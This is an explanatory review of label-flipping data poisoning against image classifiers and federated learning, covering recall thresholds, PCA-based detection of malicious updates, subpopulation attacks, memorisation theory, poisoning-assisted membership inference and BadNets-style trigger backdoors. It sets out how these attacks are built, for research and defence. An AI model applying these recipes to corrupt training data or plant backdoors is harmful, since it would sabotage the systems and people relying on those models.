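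Recall reached zero at 40% flipped labels, below the 50% threshold for unmistakable pictures. Many CIFAR-10 dogs are hard to recognize. The pictures measure only 32 by 32 pixels, and even without an attack the network classified 200 of the 1,000 test dogs as cats. The server's random selection of participants probably lowered recall too. When 20 of 50 participants are malicious, a random draw of five has a malicious majority about 31% of the time, and in those rounds the false labels outnumber the true ones.

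The damage was much smaller with 10% malicious participants. Source recall fell by a little over 6 points for each of three CIFAR-10 flips, and by 2 to 10 points for three Fashion-MNIST flips. A second set of averages in the paper gives 6 to 10 points for CIFAR-10. The target class gained up to 3 points of recall, as the calculation predicts, and the changes in all other classes totaled at most 0.34 points. The condition for the limit on accuracy loss therefore held almost exactly.

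*A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* cites a 10% fall in recall when 4% of participants are malicious. That figure comes from relabelling coats as shirts, for which the paper's own table of averages shows a fall of 7.2 points. With the same 4% of participants malicious, recall for trousers fell by only 0.4 points.

### Which classes are easiest to attack

Tolpegin and colleagues expected classes that the network already confused to be the easiest to attack, and chose their class pairs to test this. For each pair, the table shows how many test images of the source class the unpoisoned network misclassified as the target class, and by how many percentage points the attack reduced source recall.

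| Source → target | Confused before the attack | Recall lost, 30% malicious | Recall lost, 50% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane → bird | 16 | 48.3 | 70.5 |
| Automobile → truck | 56 | 36.3 | 54.7 |
| Dog → cat | 200 | 49.5 | 69.2 |
| Trouser → dress | 18 | 40.3 | 42.0 |
| Coat → shirt | 51 | 28.7 | 58.9 |
| Shirt → T-shirt | 118 | 19.9 | 43.4 |

The pairs of classes that the network confused most often were not reliably the most vulnerable. Airplanes, which the network rarely mistook for birds, lost about as much recall as dogs, and shirts lost less than trousers at 30%.

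This result is compatible with the ambiguity calculation because the two concern different pictures. The confusion count covers pictures that the network already gets wrong, where the attacker has nothing to gain. The calculation concerns pictures that the network still gets right by a small margin, and the count doesn't measure how many of those there are. Dogs also started with a recall of about 69%, so their recall had less room to fall than that of airplanes. The experiment's six pairs differ in both source and target, so it can't separate the effect of a close target from the effect of a fragile source. A better test would keep the source class fixed and vary the target.

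Some later attacks do choose the target by closeness. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* describes one that uses the shared model to turn each image into a list of features, finds the centre of each class, and picks the class whose centre is nearest to that of the source class. When participants hold very different mixes of data, one participant's centres may not match those of the others. In that case, the attacker tries each possible false label on their source images and keeps the one that produces the smallest gradient, because the model would need to change least to predict it. This is a more direct measure of closeness than a count of past mistakes.

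### The last rounds matter most

Tolpegin and colleagues also varied when the malicious participants took part. When they joined only before round 75, source recall dropped during those rounds, then recovered quickly and ended about where it would have been without an attack, although a few CIFAR-10 runs took 50 to 100 extra rounds to recover. The poisoning faded because the honest participants kept supplying correctly labelled pictures of the source class.

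When the malicious participants joined only from round 75 onwards, source recall swung sharply from round to round, depending on how many of them the server picked. It could fall by 40 to 60 points when the server picked three or four more of them than in the previous round, and rise by as much when it picked about that many fewer.

The outcome therefore depended heavily on the final round. The finished model's source recall averaged 12 points lower on CIFAR-10, and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST, when the server picked at least one malicious participant in that round than when it picked none. If five of the 50 participants are malicious and the server picks five at random, it picks no malicious ones about 58% of the time, so the average loss of 6 points on CIFAR-10 probably combines runs with almost no damage and runs with twice the average loss.

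An attacker may be able to improve these odds. Google's Gboard keyboard trains only on phones that are charging and on Wi-Fi, so many honest phones are unavailable during the day, but an attacker could leave their own phones plugged in. Tolpegin and colleagues simulated this by giving each place in a round a 60% to 90% chance of going to a malicious participant. With at least 10% malicious participants, source recall could fall by more than 20 points. With fewer, the higher chance of selection made little difference because the attacker soon ran out of devices to send.

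### Spotting the malicious updates

Tolpegin and colleagues identify attackers from the parameter changes that each participant sends to the server. The last layer of a classifier has one output for each class. Honest participants who train on images of dogs adjust the parameters feeding the "dog" output so that it responds more strongly to dogs, while attackers who have relabelled their dog images as cats adjust the same parameters so that it responds less strongly.

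The server first picks a suspected target class. For every participant in every round, it calculates how the participant's model differs from the shared one, keeping only the differences in parameters that feed that class's output. It rescales these differences so that each parameter has the same average and spread. It then applies principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most, and plots each update as a point along the top two directions.

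On both datasets, the malicious and honest updates formed visibly separate clusters, even when only 2% of the participants were malicious. The clusters remained separate over 190 rounds of training, although honest updates also change as a model improves. The method needs no clean data on the server. The server can repeat the analysis for every class if there is no reason to suspect a particular one.

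These conditions were favourable because every participant had the same mix of classes, which made honest updates resemble each other, and every attacker flipped all their source labels to the same target. *AntiFLipper* (2025), a more recent defence, looks instead for participants who report lower accuracy than the server would predict from their mix of classes. It does less well when the mixes differ greatly and attackers lie in their reports.

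### Altering the pictures as well

Plain label flips can be weak against a network already trained on clean data. Zhao and Lao (2022), in *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, started from trained networks and updated them on a small poisoned dataset. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the attacker wanted the network to misclassify trucks but still recognize the other nine classes. The attacker could poison half of the update data. When that half was spread evenly over the classes, relabelling its trucks as airplanes flipped about half of all the trucks in the update data, which is right at the threshold. Yet truck recall fell by only 8 points, probably because the update used very small training steps and the network kept most of what it had learned from clean trucks.

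Relabelling the poisoned images of every class did more harm to trucks, lowering their recall by 18 points. But it also lowered recall by 33 points for deer and 19 for dogs, which defeats the purpose of a one-class attack.

Zhao and Lao's own method lowered truck recall by 51 points and no other class's by more than about 5. For each truck picture, it calculates how every pixel affects the network's scores for "truck" and "airplane", then changes the pixels slightly to raise the truck score and lower the airplane score. The attacker labels this exaggerated truck "airplane". The network has to move its decision boundary a long way to fit that label, which puts ordinary trucks on the wrong side. The method also exaggerates pictures from the other nine classes but labels them correctly, to hold those classes in place. On ImageNet, adding 100 poisoned images to 1,000 clean ones made the network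 misclassify a further 62% of the victim class.

They also tried the reverse, making one "supplanter" class absorb all the others. Updating an ImageNet network on a single altered image cut its accuracy from 75% to 7% and made it assign 86% of test images to the chosen class. A drop that large is obvious from overall accuracy, without checking recall for each class.

In *PoiCGAN*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of changing pictures and labels together to federated learning, for networks that inspect industrial products. They train an image generator on deliberately mismatched pictures and labels, so that it produces source-class pictures that already carry the target label. They describe the effect of plain flips as inconsistent, and report that their attack succeeded on average 83.97% more than the attacks they compared it with, while reducing accuracy by under 8.87%. These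 attacks require control over the pictures and a lot of computing power, which a crowd worker who can only choose labels from a menu doesn't have.

### Attacking part of a class

An attacker may not need to target a whole class. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) target a group of similar inputs, such as cars of one colour or people of one age and occupation. They define the group with a filter function that returns 1 for members and 0 for everything else. A good attack has high target damage, which is the rise in the error rate inside the group, and low collateral damage, which is the rise outside it. They measure both on new test data, so an attack that only affects inputs the attacker has already seen does not count.

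The attacker can define the group by known features, or train their own network and run a clustering algorithm on its representations of the data. The attacker's simplest option is then to take examples of the group from a separate dataset, give them all the same wrong label and add them to the training set. The victim's existing examples keep their labels, so this is label flipping only in the broader sense.

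The class-flip threshold applies here on a smaller scale. If a small group has m correctly labelled examples and the attacker adds m wrongly labelled ones, the labels are tied. The attacker therefore needs only m examples instead of half a class. On CIFAR-10, 126 added examples in a training set of about 25,000 gave the model a 74% error rate on one group, while accuracy on everything else stayed about the same.

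That group was especially vulnerable. In tests with a small network on CIFAR-10, damage averaged 30 points over the ten worst-hit groups when the attacker grouped images by their representations in a network's last layer, and 16 points when the attacker grouped them by raw pixels. An attacker can evidently change a model's predictions more easily on a group of images that a network represents in similar ways. On census records, adding as many false examples as the group had real ones raised the error rate by 47 points in the worst group, but by an average of 15 points across the worst ten. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) finds the same wide variation between groups on these census records with stronger attacks, so the variation is not just a limitation of label flipping.

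*Fragile Giants* (2024) places such attacks between those on overall accuracy and those on a fixed list of inputs, because the attacker targets a whole distribution of inputs they have never seen. The model misclassifies members of the group without needing a trigger. The attack may barely change recall for the whole class, just as an attack on one class may barely change overall accuracy. If the group makes up a tenth of the trucks, the attack can lower truck recall by at most 10 points, and accuracy by at most 1 point if there are ten equal classes. A developer would have to think of the right group before they could measure the model's recall on it.

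### Recent federated results

A model can still fail on one class when the server replaces plain averaging with a more cautious rule. *GShield* (Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) tested source-to-target flips on network traffic records, with 50 participants who held different mixes of classes. One rule it tested was Krum, which keeps the single update closest to most of the others. On one dataset, recall of the source class under Krum fell from 86% to 54% as the malicious share rose from 5% to 25%. The overall F1 score, which combines recall with the share of positive answers that are correct, stayed at about 0.97, so it did not reveal the drop.

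On a second traffic dataset, 25% malicious participants reduced source recall to below 1% under all four existing defences, although F1 remained at 0.70 or higher. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, recall stayed between 80% and 89% at the same malicious share. The same rate of flipping can therefore do far more damage to one class than to another, and results on clothing images are a poor guide to intrusion detection.

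The attack also works on models that produce pictures. *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* (2026) studies generators that draw a handwritten character of whichever class the user requests. When malicious participants labelled 3s as 2s, the generated 2s drifted towards 3s. If β (beta) is the false share of the examples labelled "2", the model learns a mixture of

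(1 − β) × real 2s + β × 3s

The paper proves that the learned 2s move closer to the 3s in proportion to β, while their statistical deviation from real 2s grows with β². An attacker who halves the share of false labels therefore does half the damage but reduces the deviation to a quarter, so a server testing whether the generated 2s still match real ones would need about four times as many of them to be equally sure.

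### Does averaging dilute the attack?

In most of these federated experiments, the attacker controls 10% or more of the participants, and critics object that no real attacker controls so many. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Bhagoji and colleagues, which found that poisoning with false labels can be largely ineffective in federated learning because the server averages a few bad updates with many good ones.

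Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) make the case in most detail in *Back to the Drawing Board*. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the participants would control 250 million phones. They consider 0.1% of participants a realistic upper limit for an attacker who can only change the data on each device. At that level, with a server that took plain averages, their strongest label-flipping attacks lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.4% to 81.4% on a set of handwritten characters. Simple precautions, such as limiting how much data each participant may contribute, prevented most of this loss. The limit helped because some of the simulated attackers held up to 100 times the usual amount.

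These experiments measured total accuracy when attackers flipped every class at once, so they can't rule out damage to a single class. On CIFAR-10, a 15-point fall in the recall of one class would by itself lower total accuracy by only 1.5 points. This leaves the question open, but the results from Tolpegin and colleagues partly support the critics. With one malicious participant in 50, dog recall did not change, and the recall of the three clothing classes fell by less than one point. Flipping 0.1% of a common class is far below any threshold calculated above, including the 17% for doubtful pictures.

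The threshold for making a model fail on one class depends on the attacker's share of the source class, which can be much larger than their share of the participants. Suppose a million phones train a model together and only 1,000 honest owners have pictures of a certain rare road sign. An attacker with 1,000 phones has 0.1% of the participants but can supply half of the labels for that sign. The server will seldom pick the attacker's phones, but no less often than it picks those of the 1,000 honest owners.

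*A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* describes an attack on rare inputs that worked best when the attacker held most of the rare examples. As honest participants came to hold more of them, their updates erased the attack. The attacker may not need to own such examples. In PoisonGAN, another attack in the survey, a malicious participant trains an image generator until the shared model classifies the generated images as the class under attack, then gives those images false labels. Dilution therefore protects classes well when many honest participants can supply examples, but it protects rare classes much less.

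## Overfitting to false labels

Flipped labels can make a model overfit, but they can also harm a model that hasn't overfitted. Which happens depends mostly on how flexible the model is.

Training a linear spam filter on flipped labels shifts or tilts its whole decision boundary, because the boundary cannot curve around individual emails. The filter then misclassifies some emails near the boundary, including some that look nothing like the flipped ones. A large neural network has enough parameters to reproduce every false label in its training set. Its boundary can stay roughly where it was except in small regions around the flipped examples, and the network misclassifies new inputs that fall in those regions.

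Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, give a definition by Vitaly Feldman that measures memorisation for one example at a time:

memorisation = P(model gives the example its label, if trained with it) − P(model gives it that label, if trained without it)

Memorisation can be measured by comparing the probability that a model predicts a picture's given label after training with that picture and after training without it. Because training involves chance, for instance in the starting parameters, each probability is the share of many training runs in which the model predicts that label. For an ordinary truck picture, the two probabilities might be 0.99 and 0.98, a difference of 0.01. For a truck labelled "deer", they might be 0.97 and 0.01, a difference of 0.96. The difference can be nearly as large for a correctly labelled truck photographed from an odd angle,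 since the model can't learn to recognise it from other pictures. Wei and colleagues cite research finding that memorising such rare examples improves accuracy, because some new inputs resemble them. A developer who suppresses all memorisation to keep a model from learning false labels may therefore lose some accuracy.

### A nearest-neighbour example

Suppose all the pictures in one region of the input space are trucks, far from any real deer, and an attacker relabels a random 10% of them as deer. A nearest-neighbour model gives each new picture the label of the most similar training picture. That label is false about 10% of the time, so the model mislabels about 10% of new truck pictures in that region.

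If the model takes a vote of the five most similar pictures instead, it goes wrong only when at least three of the five labels are false:

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.0086, or about 0.9%

The five-way vote makes less than a tenth as many errors as the single-neighbour model on new pictures, but it scores lower on the training set. Every training picture is its own nearest neighbour, so the single-neighbour model reproduces all the labels, true and false, and scores 100%. The five-way vote reproduces a flipped picture's false label only if at least two of its other four neighbours are also flipped, which happens about 5% of the time. The vote therefore agrees with only about 90% of the training labels.

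More data does not help the single-neighbour model. With a hundred times as many pictures, the nearest one will be more similar to the new truck, but its label will still be false 10% of the time. More data does improve the vote, because the developer can include more neighbours that are all similar to the truck.

However, averaging can cause errors even when every label is correct. If the training set has only two pictures of some unusual truck, and the next most similar pictures are deer, a vote among the five nearest neighbours will label a new picture of that truck as a deer. Averaging also protects only against scattered flips. An attacker who flips the labels of three neighbouring pictures can change the predicted label of any new picture that has those three among its five nearest neighbours.

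### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced all the labels in CIFAR-10 with random ones. Standard networks still reached zero training loss, with no change to the training settings. Their test accuracy was about 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. At the time, many researchers thought that the design of large networks, or regularisation (techniques that discourage complicated solutions), kept them from memorising arbitrary data on this scale.

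They repeated the test on ImageNet, with over a million random labels from 1,000 classes, and the network reached 95.20% training accuracy. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on true ones. When they randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted every label, whatever share was random, but test error rose steadily towards 90% as that share grew.

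Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labelling of n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 pictures of 3,072 numbers each, this comes to about 103,000 parameters. One network they tested had 1.6 million.

High training accuracy is therefore no evidence that the labels are correct. The stated noise level in these experiments can also be higher than the share of labels actually changed, because many of them give a random class to some share of the examples, and that class is sometimes the true one. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) point out in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* that with ten classes, a "corruption degree" of 20% changes only 18% of the labels.

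### Shared patterns first, false labels later

Networks usually learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorise individual labels. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) reported this order for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

With the usual cross-entropy loss, each example pushes up the score of its labelled class with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model currently gives that label. If ten of 100 truck pictures have assorted false labels, a ten-class network starts by giving every label a probability of about 0.1. The 90 true labels then push with a total strength of 81, and the ten false ones with a strength of 9, spread over several classes. Once the network has learned to recognise trucks, p may be 0.99 for the true labels and close to 0 for the false ones, so the true labels push with a total strength of 0.9 and the false ones with almost 10. The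 network already classifies the other 90 pictures correctly from features that trucks share, so it fits the false labels through details peculiar to each flipped picture.

*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports when small, fully connected networks memorise false labels. After five epochs (passes over the training set), the networks still gave the true label for 96% of the flipped examples when 20% of the labels were false, and for 83% when 80% were false. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6. Memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12 and was half complete by epochs 18 to 23. By epoch 200, the networks had memorised at least 96% of the false labels.

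Stopping training early enough should therefore give a model that has learned the classes but few of the false labels. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (2019) proves a version of this for networks with many more parameters than they need. As long as the parameters stay close to their starting values, training fits essentially only the correct labels, even when a constant fraction of the labels is false.

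Networks sometimes fit false labels before true ones. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks trained on arithmetic problems fitted the false answers slightly sooner than the true ones in the first epochs. Each update used the whole training set instead of a small batch, and each false answer could then contribute more to the update than each true one. A small network trained on MNIST also fitted false labels first.

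Stopping early is also not always best. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell 2,800 pictures of cats from 2,800 of dogs, and added 1,400 pictures of cars randomly labelled "cat" or "dog". Small and shallow networks got worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorised the cars. Larger, deeper ones did best after they had fitted every random label, and hardly deteriorated afterwards. The pattern was similar when the random labels were on cats and dogs, so it may not be only because cars look nothing like cats and memorising them disturbs little.

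Boncoraglio and Zdeborová reproduced this behaviour mathematically in a simpler model, in which one component learns the general rule and another provides the capacity to memorise exceptions. The balance between the two determines whether it is best to stop partway through training or at the end. They do not explain how large networks arrive at a favourable balance. Where it is best to train to the end, the false labels may still have done harm, but stopping sooner would not have reduced it.

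All of this applies to false labels without a pattern. If an attacker relabels 60% of the trucks in CIFAR-10 as deer, 3,000 pictures support the rule "trucks are deer", and a network should learn it as early as any other rule. Early stopping would then protect very little. The developer also needs labelled pictures to decide when to stop, and if the same attacker has flipped those labels too, the most thoroughly poisoned model will score best.

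### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Even a model that fits every false label may do well on new inputs. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify learning methods by how their error changes as the training set grows while the noise rate stays the same. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the lowest possible, tempered if it settles at a higher level still better than guessing, and catastrophic if the model ends up no better than guessing, which for K equally common classes means an error rate of 1 − 1/K.

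The single-neighbour model above is tempered because its error stays at 10% however much data it has. A vote among a fixed number of neighbours is also tempered, but it becomes benign if the number of neighbours grows roughly as the logarithm of the dataset's size.

Mallinar and colleagues worked out conditions for kernel regression, which predicts a value for a new input by combining the training labels according to similarity. What matters is how strongly the method favours smooth functions over finely detailed ones. If that preference follows a power law with exponent α (alpha), and the noise in the labels has variance σ², the squared error settles at

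ασ², which is (α − 1)σ² above the minimum

For one common measure of similarity, the Laplace kernel, α is (d + 1)/d for d-dimensional data. The excess error is then σ²/d, which is as large as the noise in one dimension and a tenth of it in ten. The Gaussian kernel favors smooth functions much more strongly, and overfitting with it is catastrophic because a very smooth function has to swing widely elsewhere to pass through a false value. With either kernel, adding a fixed penalty on complicated solutions makes the result benign, because the function no longer has to fit every label. The derivation relies on approximations from statistical physics, though simulations agreed with it.

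In these experiments, neural networks that fitted every false label showed tempered overfitting. On two-class versions of CIFAR-10 and a house-number image dataset, the error on clean test images rose roughly linearly with the flip rate. The slope was close to one, so flipping 10% of the labels produced about 10% error, the same as copying the label of the nearest training example. When training stopped at the best moment, overfitting was close to benign. The datasets were of moderate size at most, so very large models might behave differently.

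A slope of one is much worse than the result of Lu and colleagues, whose ResNet-18 lost only 0.16 points when they added 3% wrongly labelled examples. Perhaps their networks had not memorised all the false labels. The comparison suggests that resistance to label noise depends as much on how people train a network as on the network itself.

*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that proofs of benign overfitting in networks usually require inputs with many more dimensions than there are training examples. CIFAR-10, with 3,072 dimensions and 50,000 examples, doesn't meet this condition. The same paper finds harmful overfitting when the dimension is fixed. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) proved that overfitting is tempered in deep networks with two-valued parameters, without requiring very high or very low input dimension. *Deep lifts* (2026)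 considers an adversary who sees all the inputs and then chooses which numerical labels to alter, each by a limited amount. Its guarantee levels off at an error proportional to the share of altered labels, which is also tempered behaviour.

*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) distinguishes the label noise a model stores from the noise that affects its predictions on new inputs. Any model that fits all the labels has to store all the noise, so storage can't explain why such models differ so much on new inputs. Nikolaou trained five methods on 4,096 examples of an artificial task in which 15% of the labels were false on average, and each method fitted 99.9% of the training labels. The table shows how far each method's error rate exceeded the lowest possible rate.

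| Method | Excess error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Memorise-and-smooth | 0.1 |
| Random forest | 0.5 |
| Gradient boosting | 6.4 |
| Single nearest neighbour | 12.5 |
| Single decision tree | 13.1 |

Nikolaou built the memorise-and-smooth method to show that a model can memorise every false label and almost never use one on a new input. The method looks up the stored label for any input in the training set and takes a majority vote for any other. A random forest does something similar by averaging many trees, which is consistent with its small losses in Khan and Abusaqer's experiments.

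A developer can estimate how much label noise affects a model's predictions by training two models with the same method on separate halves of the data and checking how often they disagree on unlabelled inputs. Nikolaou found this a good way to choose between flexible models, but it can fail when the flips mostly go from one class to another, because both halves then contain the same false pattern and the models can agree on the wrong answer.

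A network that has memorised false labels may also hold more information about the true classes than its answers reflect. Ketha and Ramaswamy took such networks and found the main directions along which a layer's outputs varied for each class. They then assigned each test image to the class whose directions fitted it best. With one exception, every network had at least one layer where this method was much more accurate on test images than the network's own answers. For one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it more than doubled the accuracy. They found the directions using the same corrupted labels, so the improvement probably comes from pooling many examples per class, as in the five-way vote.

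### Can an attacker cause overfitting on purpose?

An attacker who flips random labels can expect a large network to memorise them if it trains for long enough. But if error rises in direct proportion to the share of flipped labels, with a slope of one, flipping another 1 per cent of the labels adds only about one percentage point of error. The attack would do far more damage if it made the network overfit the correct labels as well, so that it fitted the whole training set but still did badly on new pictures.

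Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, made several copies of each training picture, blanked out some pixels, and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network until it had memorised these labels, then continued training it on the original pictures with their true labels. The network fitted the true labels perfectly, but on CIFAR-10 a ResNet-18 trained this way reached only 56.0% test accuracy, compared with 84.8% for one that started from random parameters. The largest drop in test accuracy in their experiments was about 40 percentage points.

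After memorising random labels, the network has a very convoluted decision boundary. Plain training on the true labels then changes that boundary only as much as it needs to fit them. Liu and colleagues found that the parameters moved about 0.2, relative to their size, from this bad starting point, compared with 0.9 from an ordinary one.

Common training techniques undo most of the damage. The table shows the ResNet-18's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. Augmentation means training on randomly cropped and mirrored images, a weight penalty discourages large parameters, and momentum carries part of each parameter update into the next.

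| Training on true labels | Ordinary start | Start from random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84.8 | 56.0 |
| With weight penalty | 87.4 | 83.2 |
| With momentum | 89.2 | 89.0 |
| With augmentation | 93.4 | 89.4 |
| With augmentation and weight penalty | 94.7 | 94.2 |

This attack needs control over the training schedule, because the random labels have to be used first and then removed. Someone who can only edit a label file cannot do this. A supplier of pretrained parameters could, but most developers use at least one of these techniques, and the damage would show up in an ordinary accuracy test.

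Researchers have also studied why training on clean data does not reach such bad solutions. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) measured the volume of the region of parameter space around a trained network where the training loss stays low. Networks trained on extra, wrongly labelled examples also fitted the clean data, but they usually sat in much smaller regions. On subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10, adding about 3% of mislabelled data was enough for a noticeable difference. Halving a region's width in each of N directions shrinks its volume by a factor of 2ᴺ, and networks have millions of parameters, so training is very unlikely to land in one of these smaller regions by chance.

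This means that an attacker has to rely on the false labels or a manipulated starting point. This does not protect the developer once the false labels are in the training set, because the larger regions no longer fit all the data. A region's volume is also a poor measure of how well a network will perform on new inputs. Fan and colleagues found that networks trained on very little data were in the largest regions and did badly on new inputs.

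Some evidence suggests that memorising false labels makes a network quicker to memorise more. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022) trained one network on clean CIFAR-10 labels and another with 50% label noise, then trained each on a single picture of a deer labelled "cat". The first network took 99 steps to adopt the false label and the second took two. A proof for two-layer networks supports the same conclusion. An attacker who can add false labels over several rounds of retraining might therefore find the later rounds easier, though the experiment did not test such an attack.

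### Greater vulnerability to small changes

Memorising flipped labels can make a model more vulnerable to adversarial examples, a weakness that clean accuracy does not measure. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misclassifies it. Ordinary pictures may rarely fall in the small region around a flipped training picture where the model predicts the wrong label, but an attacker can alter a nearby picture so that it does.

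Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) showed this with a simple task in *How benign is benign overfitting?*. They took one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1, generated 4,000 training examples by adding random noise to the pixels, and flipped some of the labels. For one pixel-noise setting, networks that fitted all the labels kept a test error close to zero over a range of flip rates, but their error on adversarial examples rose sharply. Most of the successful adversarial examples lay close to flipped training examples in the network's representation of the data. Far fewer adversarial examples succeeded early in training, before the network had memorised the flips. On the full MNIST dataset, adversarial error also rose much faster with the flip rate than ordinary error.

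A common defence is to train on adversarial examples, which makes it harder for a network to learn small regions around individual mislabelled images. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST, about 9,000 images. An ordinary network fitted all of them. A network trained on adversarial examples failed to fit 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels, but it still fitted roughly seven out of eight of the false labels.

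Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, proved a general result for two classes. Let ρ be the largest change the attacker can make to an input, and let N be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover all the possible inputs. If each label is false with probability η, and the training set has at least

(8N/η) ln(2N/δ)

examples, then with probability 1 − δ, at least a quarter of new inputs are vulnerable in any model that fits all the labels. With enough data, many of the balls contain a flipped example, and every other input in such a ball is within reach of it. For N = 100, a flip rate of 1% and δ = 5%, this takes about 660,000 examples.

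For real images, N is so large that Paleka and Sanyal estimate the theorem would need 10⁷⁸⁴ examples to apply to MNIST, where experiments show the effect with 50,000. They also prove that the requirement can't be much lower for models in general, since some models can fit every false label and stay robust. The boundaries of real networks must therefore make the pockets larger than necessary, and nobody has fully explained why.

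Random flips make a network almost as vulnerable to altered inputs as chosen flips do, unlike in attacks on overall accuracy. With a somewhat larger training set and twice the allowed change to the input, random flips produce at least half the vulnerability of the best possible choice. Paleka and Sanyal compared real annotators' errors with random flips at the same rates, about 9% on CIFAR-10 and 40% on CIFAR-100, and the random flips left the network more vulnerable in both cases. Annotators tend to mislabel unusual pictures, and a false label on such a picture makes few others vulnerable because few are similar to it.

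The problem can persist even when overfitting is benign, meaning that ordinary error stays close to the minimum. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proves for regression that fitting noise can in this case make the error on adversarial inputs grow very large, even when the true relationship is robust.

### Leaking the training data

False labels can also expose other people's data. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a person's record tries to find out whether a model was trained on it. If the model was trained only on patients with a certain disease, confirming that the record was used reveals the person's diagnosis.

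*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) uses a nearest-neighbour vote to explain how poisoning helps an attacker find out whether an example is in the training set. Suppose the model labels a picture by majority vote among its five nearest neighbours, and the attacker wants to know whether a picture of a truck was used in training. The attacker adds four exact copies of it, two labelled "truck" and two labelled "deer", plus a slightly altered copy labelled "deer". If the original is in the training set, the five nearest pictures are the original and the four exact copies, and "truck" wins by three votes to two. If it isn't, the altered copy takes the fifth place and "deer" wins by three to two. A single query with the picture therefore reveals whether the original is in the training set, provided that no other training picture is as similar to it as the altered copy.

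The attacker needs the original picture to make as much difference as possible to the model's answer, and it does so when false labels create a near-tie. Adding many correctly labelled copies would not work, because the model would memorise the picture thoroughly whether or not the original was in the training data, so its answer would not reveal whether the original was there.

The attack gives less clear results on neural networks, but it still works much better than membership inference without poisoning. With eight poisoned examples, 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 training data, Tramèr and colleagues correctly identified 59% of the pictures in the training set, compared with 7% without poisoning. In both cases, they wrongly identified 0.1% of the pictures outside the training set as belonging to it. Poisoning had the largest effect on the examples that were hardest to identify without it. This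 is label flipping only in the broader sense, because the attackers add new examples with false labels. They must also choose their target before training begins. An attacker who supplies half of the training data does not have to choose a target, as might happen when two companies train a model jointly. In that setting, poisoning made membership inference eight times as precise across all of the other party's records.

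## How a trigger-based backdoor differs from a label flip

A few symbols make the difference between the two attacks exact. Let f be the trained model, x an ordinary input, y its true class and t the label the attacker wants. Let T be the operation that adds the trigger, for instance by pasting a patch into a corner of the picture. An attacker who flips labels wants

f(x) ≠ y for many ordinary inputs x

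and, if the aim is to turn trucks into deer, f(x) = t whenever x is a truck. An attacker who plants a backdoor wants two things at once:

f(x) = y and f(T(x)) = t

*Label-Smoothed Backdoor Attack* (Peng, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) gives essentially this pair of equations. The attacker needs f(x) = y as much as f(T(x)) = t, because a developer who saw wrong answers on ordinary inputs might throw the model away. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs with y ≠ t for which f(T(x)) = t.

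A label flip therefore changes the model's answers on inputs the developer has many examples of, while a backdoor changes them on inputs with the trigger, and almost none of those exist until the attacker makes them.

### BadNets

The standard method for planting a trigger-based backdoor comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). *BadNets* considers a developer who pays someone else to train a network, or downloads a trained one, and accepts it only if it reaches a target accuracy on a private set of test images.

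The attacker picks a random share of the training pictures, makes copies that carry the trigger, gives the copies the desired false label, and trains the network on the original pictures and the copies together. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) covers the exception, a backdoor that an attacker plants by changing only the labels.

Gu and colleagues first used a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner of MNIST digits as the trigger. They trained a separate network for each of the 90 ways to mislabel one digit as another. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of the triggered digits did not get the attacker's label. In another version, the trigger was meant to make the network label each digit as the next one up, and it did so for more than 99% of the pictures.

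They then attacked a network that sorts American traffic signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. Depending on the sticker, the network classified between 90% and 94% of the marked stop signs as speed limits. They also put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

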